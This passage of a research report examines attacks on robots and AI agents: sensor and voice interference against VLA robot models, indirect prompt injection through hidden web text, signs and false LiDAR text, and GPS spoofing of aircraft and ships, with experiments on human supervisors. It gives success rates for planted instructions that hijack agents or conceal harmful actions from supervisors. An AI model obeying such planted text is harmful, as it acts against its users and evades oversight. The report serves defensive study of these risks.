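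Lu and colleagues say the other three models did better partly because they use several cameras. Under the counting rules described earlier, extra cameras help only if the interference does not reach them all.

The effect also depended on the kind of damage. Blinding, truncation and blur can remove the information that shows where an object is, while stripes and projected images usually leave objects recognizable. Even at full strength, the stripes from electromagnetic interference barely affected any model except OpenVLA. Performance dropped most on long tasks, probably because each additional step is another chance to fail. Under the strongest blur, pi0 completed 82 percent of the Spatial tasks but only 30.8 percent of the Long ones.

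A false voice instruction reduced OpenVLA-OFT's success on the Spatial tasks from 97.6 to 7 percent and on the other three task sets to 0, although this model had coped well with most of the camera interference. The model has a component that uses the instruction to adjust how it processes images, so that it follows instructions more closely. This component probably made it follow the false ones too. The false instruction told the arm not to move, so these failures would have been safer than many others.

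When the models received no instruction, their success depended on how clearly the scene indicated the task. OpenVLA-OFT still completed 97.6 percent of the Object tasks, because each scene in that set goes with only one task. It completed 10.2 percent of the Goal tasks, where one scene fits many instructions. A supervisor therefore cannot assume that a robot has received its instruction correctly just because it is doing something sensible.

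### The same interference on a real arm

Lu and colleagues then tested a real robot arm with two cameras and a microphone. They trained each model on one hour of demonstrations of a single task, picking up a block and placing it elsewhere. Each model attempted the task ten times under each kind of interference, with settings chosen from the simulation.

In the table, the percentage is the simulated success rate averaged over the four task sets, at the highest strength for camera interference. The second figure is the number of successes in ten real attempts.

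| Interference | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | pi0 | pi0-fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77%, 5 | 97%, 8 | 94%, 10 | 86%, 10 |
| Laser blinding | 0%, 0 | 48%, 0 | 53%, 0 | 61%, 0 |
| Projected image | 39%, 0 | 93%, 1 | 91%, 1 | 84%, 0 |
| Laser stripes | 6%, 0 | 83%, 0 | 76%, 3 | 78%, 0 |
| Electromagnetic stripes | 46%, 0 | 96%, 0 | 93%, 6 | 84%, 0 |
| Truncation | 2%, 0 | 66%, 0 | 76%, 0 | 76%, 0 |
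| Ultrasound blur | 0%, 0 | 45%, 0 | 61%, 1 | 68%, 0 |
| Drowned-out voice | 0%, 0 | 62%, 7 | 18%, 0 | 38%, 3 |
| False voice | 47%, 3 | 2%, 0 | 78%, 9 | 86%, 9 |

Lu and colleagues conclude that simulated and real-world results agree strongly, and the voice results support this conclusion. In both settings, for instance, OpenVLA-OFT obeyed the false instruction and the two pi0 models mostly ignored it.

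Camera interference did harm both in simulation and on the real arm, but the models failed much more often on the real arm. Under the strongest simulated truncation, pi0 completed about 95 percent of the tasks in two of the four sets, but it failed all ten attempts on the real arm. Even if its true success rate had been 44.8 percent, its worst simulated result under truncation, ten failures in a row would happen only about 3 times in 1,000. The gap was wider for electromagnetic stripes. At full strength in simulation, OpenVLA-OFT completed at least 90 percent of the tasks in every set, but it also failed all ten real attempts.

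The simulation may have been too easy. Lu and colleagues suggest that the pi0 models had memorized links between scenes, instructions and movements, which let them finish a familiar task with damaged images. Such memory would help less after an hour of demonstrations on a real table, where lighting and positions vary more. The real interference may also have changed from one image to the next in ways the software did not reproduce. Whatever the cause, a high score in simulation was weak evidence that the real arm would cope, though a poor score was a good warning.

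Ten attempts can establish a large effect but not a precise rate. A robot with a true success rate of 26 percent would still fail all ten attempts about one time in 20. OpenVLA succeeded only five times without interference, so its three successes under the false voice do not show that the voice affected it.

On the real arm, the interference led to four kinds of failure: the gripper opened and dropped its object, or the arm hit something, picked up the wrong object, or moved erratically. The success rates do not distinguish these failures from an arm standing still, so they do not show how often a failure was dangerous. Someone beside the arm could see it moving erratically and stop it, but would have no warning before it dropped an object.

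### Training on damaged images

Lu and colleagues also tried adversarial training, which means training a model on deliberately altered examples. They added simulated camera interference to about 30 percent of the training data, choosing its type and strength at random.

The largest gains were for OpenVLA under medium blur. Its success rate rose from 0 to 66.6 percent on the Object tasks and from 0.2 to 56.8 percent on the Spatial tasks. Under medium truncation, its success rate on the Object tasks rose only from 0.6 to 3.4 percent. On the Long tasks, its success rate under a projected image fell from 14 to 11.8 percent. The other models had less room to improve because they had mostly done well already, but OpenVLA-OFT improved from 36.2 to 92.2 percent on the Long tasks under blur.

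The training reduced performance on undisturbed tasks. Lu and colleagues report an average decline of approximately 3 percent. This matches the result for OpenVLA, whose average success fell by just under 3 percentage points, but the average decline across all four models was 1.4 points. pi0 had a larger decline on the Long tasks, where its success fell from 85.2 to 77.4 percent.

The models faced the same six kinds of camera interference in the test as in training, so the gains do not show that they could handle an unfamiliar kind. The training did not cover false voices, and the results come only from simulations with medium-strength interference. The untrained models coped worse on the real arm than in simulation, so the benefit of the training may also be smaller there.

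### Software agents and content that people do not see

Software agents act on a computer instead of in the physical world. They read web pages, emails and files, then take actions such as sending a message or buying something. An agent and a person can open the same page and receive different information, because the agent may process text or data that never appears on the person's screen. This involves no false physical signal, but as in a sensor attack on a robot, everything looks normal to the supervisor while the machine acts on information the supervisor cannot see.

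*The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, November 2026) describes a harmless example, an algebra quiz with five visible questions and a sixth that software could read but a person looking at the page could not. Two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, recognized that something about the document was odd but still solved all six. In this case, anyone comparing the answers with the quiz could detect the hidden question, because there would be one answer too many.

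An attacker can use the same gap to plant instructions in material an agent will read, which is called indirect prompt injection. *AI Agent Traps* (Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, sorts this and related threats into six classes by target: the agent's perception, its reasoning, its memory, its actions, the interaction of many agents, and the human supervisor.

In one experiment that Franklin and colleagues cite, researchers hid instructions in 280 web pages. The instructions altered between 15 and 29 percent of the summaries that AI models wrote, depending on the model. In a separate benchmark, planted instructions partly took control of agents in up to 86 percent of scenarios, but the attackers fully achieved their goals much less often. Results also vary greatly between tests. Attempts to make agents leak private data succeeded about 20 percent of the time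 in one study and more than 80 percent in another.

The class that targets human supervisors has the least evidence. A compromised agent might send its supervisor so many approval requests that the supervisor stops reading them, or describe a harmful action in technical language that seems routine. Franklin and colleagues cite an incident report in which an AI tool's summary repeated harmful instructions as if they were a repair guide, but they call this class largely unexplored and more theoretical than most of the others. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six "traps"*, however, Franklin wrote on social media that every type of trap had documented proof-of-concept attacks.

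A supervisor who reads only an agent's summary can miss an attack, just as a drone operator who watches only the GPS map can. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) reports on a public competition in which a successful attack had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the agent's final response. The 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models, and 8,648 of them, or about 3 percent, succeeded. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and even a low rate is only partly reassuring because an attacker can try thousands of times.

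Newer agents resist attacks better, especially with safeguards outside the model. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Anthropic tested a browser agent using Claude Opus 5 in 129 scenarios. Attacks succeeded in 3.7 percent of cases against the model alone and in none when two safeguards were active. One safeguard scans incoming material for hidden instructions, and the other blocks dangerous actions. The test covered only browser agents. A robot's software may find dangerous actions harder to recognize, because the danger can depend on where people and objects are.

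Planted instructions already exist outside experiments, though most seem crude. According to SecurityWeek, Google's threat intelligence teams scanned stored copies of public web pages and found mainly pranks, helpful guidance, and attempts to influence search results or keep AI agents away, along with some malicious cases. Daily.dev's *AI threats in the wild* reports that malicious detections rose 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026. Google found that planted instructions are hard to count because many pages containing them are articles about the problem. In October 2026, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Barracuda had found fraudulent emails written to manipulate both AI assistants and their human users.

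### Robots that receive their readings as text

Some robots use a language model as a planner and ordinary software to describe the sensor readings to it in words. These robots can be vulnerable to planted instructions in the same way as software agents. In *RIPA*, Dorzhiev (2026) studied one such robot, a simulated wheeled one. Its software gave the planner any text the camera captured, a transcript of any speech, and a short description of nearby obstacles based on LiDAR data.

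Dorzhiev tested five language models with three forms of planted instruction, 100 times each. The instructions' success rates ranged from 0 to 100 percent and did not track model size. A model with about 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers learned in training) and another with 70 billion followed all three forms every time. Two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters never followed one form and always followed the other two. The study shows that a larger model is not necessarily safer, but it cannot show how size affects vulnerability in general because it tested only one model of each size.

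False obstacle data made the robot turn or stop, depending on the data, in all 90 runs with the one model tested, although its way was clear. Dorzhiev had expected this, because the software did not compare the obstacle description with any other source.

The robot's logs would then seem to justify its behavior, because they would show that it stopped with obstacles on all sides. Someone in the same room would see that the space around the robot was open, but a person reviewing the logs later would find no contradiction.

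Dorzhiev inserted the false LiDAR data in software, so the experiment does not show that a physical signal could have the same effect. An attacker with the same software access could have driven the wheels directly. Producing the same readings with a laser would be much harder, particularly on newer sensors. The spoken instructions were ordinary synthetic speech, which a person nearby could have heard.

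Dorzhiev also found that small samples can mislead. In five runs, one model seemed to obey a particular form of instruction every time, but in a set of 100 runs it obeyed 61 times. In 15 of the other 39 runs, the model responded slowly, which the study counted as a failed attack.

### Signs that people can read

Attackers can also give a robot instructions that people can see. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) placed misleading signs in view of a robot's camera and tested two models that interpret images and text, GPT-4o and the smaller InternVL. In driving scenes, the signs made GPT-4o choose the attacker's intended action about 82 percent of the time. In a flight simulator, a drone had always landed on a clear roof, but after a sign appeared on a roof covered in debris, it chose that roof in 92 percent of runs.

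The team also used a small robot car with another vehicle blocking its path. Without a sign, GPT-4o wrongly chose to go forward in about 4 percent of the test images. This rose to 88 percent with a printed sign on the other vehicle and 93 percent with a sign beside the path. InternVL was less affected, going from 17 percent without a sign to 54 percent with one on the vehicle and 42 percent with one beside the path. The tests measured the models' decisions, not collisions. The wording of a sign mattered more than its color or other aspects of its appearance.

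Physical signs had less effect on robots that sorted objects. *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper* (Samarakoon and Muthugala, 2026) reports 5,670 trials, in which attacks succeeded 27 percent of the time against GPT-4o, 29.4 percent against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5 percent against Qwen3-VL-32B. Simple defenses substantially reduced the risk, but each had trade-offs. All the models in these two studies are now well behind the leading ones, so the rates may not apply to a robot built today.

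A supervisor can notice, read and remove a sign, unlike ultrasound or a false GPS signal. Burbano and colleagues found that signs in Chinese, Spanish or a mixture of Spanish and English also worked, so some bystanders might see a sign without understanding it. A patterned object can be even harder to recognize as an attack. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) put a ball with a specially designed surface in view of robots that used VLA models. The surface would look to a person like an odd pattern, but the ball reduced the average success rates of pi0 and another model by 31 to 40 percent.

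A supervisor of the robot car could also check GPT-4o's written explanations of its decisions. In one case, GPT-4o generated a warning that moving forward could cause a collision, then used the sign as evidence that going ahead was safe. A supervisor who read that explanation would see both the danger and the source of the mistake, which the movements of a robot run by a VLA model would not reveal. To prevent the collision, however, the supervisor would have to read the explanation before the car moved.

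## Records of interference with systems in use

The largest public records of interference outside experiments concern satellite navigation, and they come mainly from airliners, not robots. Researchers can count interference using the positions airliners broadcast, their flight recorders or their crews' reports, but these methods give very different numbers.

### Where the best-known numbers come from

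A November 2026 news report, EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows*, credits the International Civil Aviation Organization with two figures that originated elsewhere: 36,253 interference events from January 2023 to September 2024, and 41,000 spoofed flights in one month.

The first comes from the International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, which presented it at an ICAO regional meeting in May 2025. *GPS Signal Interference Summary Report* (Faqir, 2025) lists 25,756 reports of jamming and 10,497 of spoofing that airlines submitted to IATA, a combined rate of 0.77 reports per 1,000 flights.

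The second estimate appears in OPSGROUP's *Technical Guide GPS Spoofing* (2024), an extract from the GPS Spoofing Workgroup's report. Swiss analysts based it on aircraft broadcasts between July 15 and August 15, 2024. An ICAO website also hosts the full report, which may be why journalists attribute the estimate to ICAO.

Analysts found about four times as many spoofed flights in one month of broadcasts as airlines reported to IATA in 21 months. IATA also counts losses of the GPS signal that aircraft record automatically. There were 998,073 over the same 21 months, or about 80 per 1,000 flights.

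| Count | Based on | Result | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline reports, January 2023 to September 2024 | Crews and airlines | 36,253 events | Events nobody noticed or reported |
| Aircraft recordings, same period | Onboard data | 998,073 signal losses | Spoofing that leaves the receiver with a position |
| Broadcasts, July 15 to August 15, 2024 | Published positions | 41,000 spoofed flights | Areas with few aircraft or ground stations |

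The recorded rate is about 100 times the reported rate. This ratio does not measure the share of attacks that crews failed to report, because an aircraft can lose the signal several times on one flight, some losses have causes other than attacks, and the two collections cover different sets of flights.

Some figures also change as people repeat them. *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference* (2026), by CANSO, the association of air traffic control providers, says spoofing and jamming rose from 300 incidents a day in January 2024 to more than 3,000 in August, citing the workgroup's report. OPSGROUP's guide counts only spoofed flights and gives a rise from 300 to about 1,500 a day. CANSO's tenfold increase may therefore compare spoofing alone in January with spoofing and jamming together in August.

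### Figures from 2026

Interference was still common in 2025 and 2026, but estimates of its growth differ. IATA (2026) announced that reports of jamming rose 67 percent between 2023 and 2025 and reports of spoofing rose 193 percent. Automatic recordings show a smaller increase. According to IATA's *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026), aircraft lost the GPS signal 39.9 times per 1,000 flights in 2023, 56.1 in 2024 and a provisional 57.1 in 2025. Reports may have risen faster because crews became more willing to report interference or better at recognizing it. Spoofing may also have grown faster than jamming, which a count of lost signals would largely miss. IATA is developing a separate measure for spoofing.

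Even IATA's automatic counts are inconsistent. Its 2025 presentation gives a rate of about 80 losses per 1,000 flights, far above both annual rates for the same period, so IATA presumably changed how it counts losses or selects flights. The annual series is a better guide to the trend than to the number of aircraft that encountered interference.

*ADS-B Data Analysis for GNSS Interference Mapping* (Barodzka, 2026) reports that interference affected more than 1,500 flights a day in 2025, and more than 122,000 flights in the first four months of that year. The four-month total averages only about 1,000 flights a day. It may cover a smaller area, since *Interference in European Skies* (UT Radionavigation Laboratory, 2025) attributes a nearly identical total to a report that six European states prepared for ICAO.

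In June 2026, BNN.LV's *GPS signāla traucējumi Latvijas gaisa telpā saglabājas augstā līmenī* (2026) described hundreds of GPS disruptions in Latvian airspace. Noëth's *Dozens of aircraft affected by suspected GPS jamming over The Netherlands* (2026) described a suspected jamming incident on November 9 that affected dozens of aircraft over and around the Netherlands.

### How a broadcast reveals a false position

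Most airliners work out their position with GPS and broadcast it about twice a second through a system called ADS-B. The broadcasts are not encrypted, so anyone with a suitable receiver can collect them. *Global Incidents of Aviation Spoofing in 2024-2025* (Lo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how analysts use these broadcasts to find interference.

Each broadcast includes a measure of how reliable the position is, and low values from many aircraft in one area suggest jamming. Spoofing is easiest to recognize when a position jumps. An airliner cruising at 900 km/h travels 2.5 kilometers in ten seconds, so if its reported position moves 200 kilometers in that time, at least one of the positions is false. Another strong sign of spoofing is several aircraft reporting the same position at the same time.

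Aircraft also measure altitude from air pressure, which a false GPS signal does not affect. A sudden change in the difference between the pressure altitude and the GPS altitude can therefore reveal spoofing. Lo and colleagues knew of no public spoofing map that used this check.

All these methods have gaps. A false position that drifts slowly, as in the Norwegian test described earlier, may never produce an impossible jump. The broadcasts do not show a spoofed aircraft's true position, so analysts have to estimate its route from its positions before and after the spoofing. OPSGROUP could find a last genuine position for only 17,000 of its 41,000 flights, partly because jamming often came before the spoofing.

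A map can also show no interference because no aircraft are there to broadcast. Lo and colleagues found spoofing almost daily near the India-Pakistan border from mid-2024, but none for a short period in late April and early May 2025. The two countries were fighting in the air at the time and airliners were avoiding the area, so Lo and colleagues think the gap reflects missing data rather than a pause in the spoofing.

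Other records come from inside the aircraft. *Boeing's Approach to Mitigating the Impacts of GNSS RFI* (Thomas, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) describes software that Boeing uses to log the symptoms of interference and where they occurred, and to send the data back to the company. Such a log can preserve evidence that a crew had no time to write down.

### Jamming, spoofing or a fault

Investigators cannot tell from a lost position alone what caused it. IATA lists solar storms, signal reflections and malfunctioning television transmitters as possible causes, alongside deliberate jamming. A field investigation near Guarulhos airport in Brazil identified a cell phone tower as a possible source of interference. IATA asks airlines to rule out equipment failure before they report an event to radio-frequency authorities.

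Pilots have to act before anyone has ruled out possible causes of a problem. Franklin (2026) notes in *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing*, a guide on the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's website, that crews may not know at first whether the problem is in their own aircraft or affects everyone nearby.

Information from other crews can help a crew recognize interference. *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping* (Haley and Goward, 2026) reports that crews on seven ships approaching the Port of Long Beach in California used their radios during GPS interference late on January 29, 2026. One ship with a wrong position may have a broken receiver, but if seven have the same trouble at once, an outside cause is far more likely. The supervisor of a single robot usually cannot make this comparison.

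A false signal can corrupt the satellite orbit data that a GPS receiver stores. OPSGROUP warns that a receiver may appear to recover when the aircraft leaves the affected area but produce false positions hours later. By then there is no false signal to detect, so the problem looks like a fault. In IATA's sample of about 370,000 flights, receivers often took more than 30 minutes to recover.

Some symptoms are obvious. Crews have seen clocks showing the wrong time, and an image from an Airbus A320 over Iraq shows a GPS ground speed of zero while the aircraft was cruising. The Wall Street Journal (2024) reported that one crew leaving Cyprus saw a "severe map shift," and that a Boeing 787 abandoned two landings after losing GPS, one of them 50 feet above the ground.

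False positions can also trigger the system that warns pilots about approaching terrain. Aircraft in IATA's program recorded 15,023 of these warnings while cruising, when the ground is normally thousands of meters below. Pilots can often tell that such a warning is false, but they have to judge it when other instruments may also be wrong.

Airliners have alternatives to GPS, including inertial sensors, radio beacons and air traffic controllers who may be able to track them by radar. After some of the first spoofing incidents in 2023, crews could not navigate without directions from controllers. In 2025, IATA counted 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights, and its director general, Willie Walsh, said that backup systems keep flights safe despite interference. A robot with one receiver and one remote supervisor may not have comparable backups.

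### Accidents at sea

Ships also broadcast their positions through the Automatic Identification System (AIS). RNTF's *367,000-Ship Study, 22 GPS Spoofing Hot Spots* (2026) reports that Georgia Tech researchers studied 367,000 ships and identified 22 spoofing hot spots. RNTF's *Insurers brace for mega-claims as jamming and spoofing incidents ramp up* (2026) reports that insurers are increasingly worried about such interference. It is much harder to show that interference caused a particular accident than to identify where it occurs.

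On May 10, 2025, the container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground near Jeddah, Saudi Arabia. Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing* reports that the ship had left its intended course on the way from Sudan. Its broadcast position had jumped repeatedly and at one point was about 80 kilometers inland, according to Maritime Risk International's *Spoofing grounding* (2025).

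Several companies that analyze ship movements blamed interference, with different degrees of confidence. *GPS Spoofing Suspected in Containership’s Grounding Near Jeddah Port* (Schuler, 2025) reported that Windward considered spoofing the likely cause. Two days later, *Pole Star Confirms GPS Interference Caused MSC ANTONIA Grounding* (Schuler, 2025) reported a firmer conclusion from a manager at Pole Star Global, who said false signals had given the crew inaccurate positions. The article calls this jamming, but it fits this section's definition of spoofing. Soon after the grounding, Shipwreck Log's *MSC Antonia* reported that the cause was under investigation and the owner had not commented.

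The ship's broadcasts are good evidence of interference but much weaker evidence of what misled the crew, because they don't show what the officers saw or believed. A position 80 kilometers inland would be easy to reject. The crew may have followed a smaller, more plausible error, or recognized the interference and then misjudged the ship's position without GPS.

The causes of a collision five weeks later are even less clear. On June 17, 2025, the oil tankers *Front Eagle* and *Adalynn* collided in the Gulf of Oman and caught fire. Inside GNSS's *GNSS Interference in Ship Collision, Fires, Grounding* reports that *Front Eagle* turned sharply right just before the collision and that someone was interfering with GPS in the area at the time. Windward also reported false positions and lost signals in the region. Lloyd's List reported that *Front Eagle*'s tracking data had shown interference more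 than 24 hours before the collision.

MarineLink's *UAE Cites "Navigational Error" as Crash Cause Near Strait of Hormuz* (2025) reports that the United Arab Emirates' energy ministry, citing preliminary information, instead blamed a navigational misjudgment by one of the ships. *Front Eagle*'s operator called the collision a navigational incident. A British maritime monitor had no evidence that hostile activity caused it, according to FreightWaves' *‘Dark fleet’ tanker collision sparks fire near Strait of Hormuz*. A misjudgment and interference could both have contributed, since a false position can lead to a bad decision. But interference in the area does not show that either crew relied on a false position, and it makes the recorded tracks less reliable evidence of how the ships moved.

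The best-documented case involves a fault. In May 2022, a pilot was guiding the bulk carrier *Rosco Poplar* through the Great Barrier Reef when one of its three GPS units began giving a false position, probably because of a problem with its antenna. gCaptain's *Near Grounding Incident in Great Barrier Reef Attributed to GPS Malfunction* reports that the false position appeared on all the navigation equipment, including the electronic chart and the radars. Every display used the faulty unit, so the other two could not help. The pilot and crew did not know the position was false, and the ship came within 200 meters of a reef.

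The operator monitoring ship traffic from shore saw an unusual grounding alert but judged it to be an error, so the ship received no timely warning, according to *Pilotage competency assurance safety recommendation after near grounding in Great Barrier Reef*, by the ATSB, Australia's transport accident investigator. A deliberate false signal could have caused the same problem for both the crew and the operator.

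### Stolen cargo and a captured drone

Thieves in the United States have stolen more than $100 million of equipment bound for data centers since June 2026. RNTF's *Highway thieves are spoofing GPS to steal millions in data center-bound cargo* (2026) reproduces part of an Ars Technica article that draws on NBC News interviews with industry leaders, consultants and investigators. In one of the largest thefts, someone falsified the tracking coordinates to prevent digital monitoring. A dispatcher relying on those coordinates would have seen the wrong location for the cargo.

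This may not have been a sensor attack. The thieves mainly used fraud and hacked business accounts, and they could have altered the coordinates in software without sending a false signal to a GPS receiver. The dispatcher's map could look the same in both cases, but authenticated satellite signals would help only against a false signal. Calling the driver would not be a reliable check, because some drivers were working with the thieves.

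Mexico's government estimated in 2020 that thieves had used some form of GPS interference device in 85 percent of cargo thefts there. If such a device only jams the signal, the dispatcher's map shows a gap instead of a false route.

How Iran captured an American RQ-170 drone in December 2011 is still disputed. The drone appeared almost intact when Iran displayed it, and an Iranian engineer told The Christian Science Monitor that specialists had cut its control link and falsified its GPS position so that it landed in Iran. American officials blamed a malfunction. The drone's condition shows that it came down fairly gently, but not why, so the engineer's claim of spoofing remains unproven. If the link had failed, whether because of an attack or a fault, the remote crew would have had little information about what was happening.

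### Drones and ground robots

Drones are often the intended targets of the spoofing that affects airliners. OPSGROUP attributes almost all of this spoofing to conflict zones, where military units try to disrupt drones and guided weapons, and found no evidence that anyone was deliberately targeting civil aircraft. Police and security agencies also jam or spoof GPS to force drones down at major events and borders. A drone operator may therefore face interference from an authority acting to protect the public.

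The false positions offer some evidence about the targets. Many trace circles, and Lo and colleagues compared the circles' sizes and speeds with how different aircraft fly. In Myanmar, most circles were less than 200 meters across, which may suit small commercial drones like those that opponents of the military government use. Circles in Russia were several kilometers across and better matched larger drones or cruise missiles. These inferences come from airliners' broadcasts, which do not show how many drones followed the false signals.

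The counts are also of little use for judging interference with delivery robots, farm machines or driverless cars. Barodzka warns against treating the maps as a picture of conditions on the ground. An airliner at 10,000 meters has a line of sight to ground transmitters up to about 360 kilometers away, but for a robot's antenna one meter above flat ground, the limit is less than 4 kilometers. A robot may therefore work normally beneath an area where airliners lose GPS, or encounter a weak jammer in the next street that no airliner detects. RNTF's *ADS-B interference mapping and GNSS* (2026) also describes the opposite mistake of assuming that only aviation has a problem because the maps use data from aircraft.

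### What missing records can mean

The evidence on laser, ultrasonic and electromagnetic attacks in the earlier sections came from researchers' experiments. Records of malicious use would be hard to collect even if such attacks occurred. The record could be thin for several reasons, with different implications for supervisors.

Such attacks may be rare. One satellite-navigation spoofer can affect every receiver over a wide area, including many its operator did not target. Lo and colleagues found six separate spoofing patterns in Myanmar on one day, and the most common appeared in broadcasts from 37 aircraft. A laser usually affects one sensor, and most ultrasonic and electromagnetic attacks have worked only at short range. Even if the same number of people attempted each kind of attack, satellite-navigation spoofing would affect far more machines and leave far more records.

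Cost and skill may deter some attackers, but they are less convincing explanations on their own because some of the laboratory equipment was cheap. Easier alternatives probably matter more. Someone close enough to disturb a delivery robot's LiDAR could often cover the sensor or block the robot's path instead, and the cargo thieves relied mainly on fraud. Armies have a much stronger reason to use satellite spoofing because it can disrupt drones that they cannot easily reach.

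Attacks may also happen without anyone recognizing them. A false LiDAR point may disappear as soon as the signal stops, and a robot that saves only its final decisions will have no record of the disturbed reading. Its operator may restart it and blame a software error. Even a detailed log may show only that a sensor failed, as with the LiDARs that switched themselves off in the electromagnetic experiments.

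Attacks on robots could occur without any being reported. Suppose that operators report 1 percent of attacks, roughly the ratio of IATA's reported rate to its recorded rate in aviation. If 100 attacks occurred and each had the same independent chance of being reported, there would be a 37 percent chance of no reports (0.99 to the hundredth power). The true reporting rate for robots is unknown, and this calculation does not suggest that 100 attacks have happened, only that an empty record would be weak evidence against them. Thousands of attacks a year would be much more likely to produce at least one report.

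A risk that starts low can also grow. ICAO's *Updates on GNSS RFI matters and its future management* reports that early guidance offered no specific measures against spoofing because experts thought that it was difficult to carry out and that normal procedures would detect it. ICAO agrees that spoofing was difficult at the time, but by 2024 its members were calling for action against a growing threat.

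## Experiments with pilots and drone supervisors

Records of real interference rarely show what a crew saw or believed at the time. In a simulator, researchers know when a reading became false, what the display showed and what the person did next. They can also separate noticing an anomaly, such as a speed that looks wrong, from diagnosing a false signal as the cause. Pilots in these experiments usually noticed a problem eventually but often misjudged its cause.

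### Comparing a map with live video

Elfar and colleagues used a drone simulation to test whether an independent view lets a remote supervisor catch a false position. The simulation showed a map of the drones' reported positions and live video from their cameras. Each of the 36 participants flew two missions, one with a high workload and one with a low one. Whenever a drone reached a target, the participant also completed a visual task through its camera. At random moments, a request appeared on the screen to check whether a particular drone was where the map showed it.

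The participants made 641 of these checks, about 18 each, and got about 17 percent wrong. In most checks, they compared the roads on the map with those in the video, and they got 15 percent of those checks wrong. The error rate was 20 percent when they compared terrain and 19 percent when they looked for landmarks, but these differences are small enough to be due to chance.

Performance varied from session to session. Zhu, Elfar and colleagues (2018), in *Human augmentation of UAV cyber-attack detection*, report that operators' success rate in detecting attacks was above 80 percent in 65 percent of sessions. They also report that 17 percent of participants lost at least one drone because of wrong judgments.

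In a follow-up, *Operator Strategy Model Development in UAV Hacking Detection*, Zhu, Cummings and colleagues (2019) examined whether some ways of checking worked better than others. They used a statistical model to infer the stages each operator went through and their order. They found two dominant strategies, with no significant difference between them in how often operators detected attacks correctly. The experiment could have missed a small difference, but it gives designers no reason to train supervisors in one strategy rather than the other.

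An operator who is right 83 percent of the time would still raise many false alarms if attacks were rare. Suppose one check in 100 involves a false position, and the operator errs equally often on true and false positions. In 1,000 checks, the operator would catch about 8 of the 10 false positions but report about 168 true positions as false. If the operator had to find a mismatch twice before raising an alarm, the false reports would fall to about 29, and the operator would still catch about 7 of the 10. This assumes the two judgments are independent, which is doubtful if the same confusing landscape is in view both times.

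The Duke operators also had an advantage most supervisors lack, because they knew from the requests when to check and which drone to look at. The results measure how well people compare two views when asked, but don't show how often they would think to do so on their own.

A driving experiment shows how large that difference might be. The security news site Threatpost describes a test in which a team including Gang Wang used false GPS positions to change the directions that a navigation app gave to people in a driving simulator. Each of the 40 participants drove four rounds. Only two recognized the attack, although all 40 had an independent view of the road.

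One of the two noticed that he was on a highway with a gas station to his right, while the app showed a local road with no gas station. He then checked the street signs, and the names did not match either. The others had the same kind of evidence but were busy driving in an unfamiliar city. In interviews afterwards, nearly all the participants said they had experienced GPS faults in real life, and only eight could correctly explain spoofing. A driver could therefore mistake for an ordinary GPS fault a mismatch that a Duke operator might have found suspicious.

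The two experiments differ in too many ways to attribute the whole gap to the requests. The drivers steered with a keyboard and mouse, used one route and had no other drivers to exchange observations with. Still, a designer who adds a video panel to a supervisor's screen should not expect the Duke success rate unless something also prompts the supervisor to use the panel.

### Noticing a problem and finding its cause

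In *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment*, 30 student pilots at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University in Florida flew a simulated Cessna 172, a small single-engine plane. Each flew three short flights during which some of the displayed data became false:

- On a flight to Fort Myers, false distances, times and headings led toward a different airport nearby.
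- On an approach to Tampa in bad weather, a false heading led toward the parallel runway, and the displayed speed was too high.
- After takeoff from Daytona Beach, the displayed speed dropped to zero.

The students took an average of 46.7 seconds to respond. The average was 52.3 seconds for the 7 beginners, 46.9 for the 14 intermediate students and 42.0 for the 9 most advanced, who had commercial licenses or instructor ratings. At the speeds planned for the first flight, the plane would cover more than 2 kilometers in 46.7 seconds.

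Students who responded to an attack did not necessarily understand it. All the students seemed at first to suspect that a radio or navigation instrument had failed, and students at every level knew little about spoofing. A wrong diagnosis can be harmless if the pilot stops relying on the false reading, but it can also lead to a dangerous correction. The researchers classed several outcomes as dangerous, including slowing down so much that the plane might stall and diving steeply to regain speed that the plane had never lost.

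The experiment differed from a real attack in several ways, which do not all bias the results in the same direction. The researchers could not falsify the moving map, so it kept showing the plane's true position. A student could discover the deviation on the first flight by comparing the map with the main flight display, whereas real GPS spoofing would normally falsify both. But the researchers also deliberately left out alarms and air traffic control, either of which might have helped the students.

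The false speeds are also a poor model of GPS spoofing, because aircraft normally measure airspeed from air pressure, which a false GPS signal does not affect. The second and third flights are therefore better evidence of how students handle a faulty instrument in general than of how they respond to GPS spoofing.

The researchers also found signs of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a first guess, about equally at all three levels. This bias would help explain why the students stuck with the idea of a broken instrument. However, a single analyst judged whether each student showed it, using criteria that nobody had validated, so the researchers treat these results as hypotheses for later work.

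Professional pilots can also take a long time to recognize a false reading that triggers no alarm. In *A View from the Cockpit*, Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues (2020) had 30 pilots qualified on the Airbus A320 fly a desktop simulator alone, with the experimenter acting as air traffic control. The false signals imitated radio systems other than GPS. In one flight, the instrument landing system, which guides aircraft down to the runway by radio, led toward a point near the runway's far end. A plane that landed there might not have had enough runway left to stop.

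Of the 30 pilots, 26 abandoned the first landing, and the other 4 saw the problem and landed by sight. The 26 abandoned it at an average height of 930 feet, just over a minute before they would have touched down. Many said everything had seemed fine until late in the approach. The clearest evidence came from an independent source, a row of lights beside the runway whose colors show whether a plane is too high or too low. The pilots could see those lights only from below the clouds.

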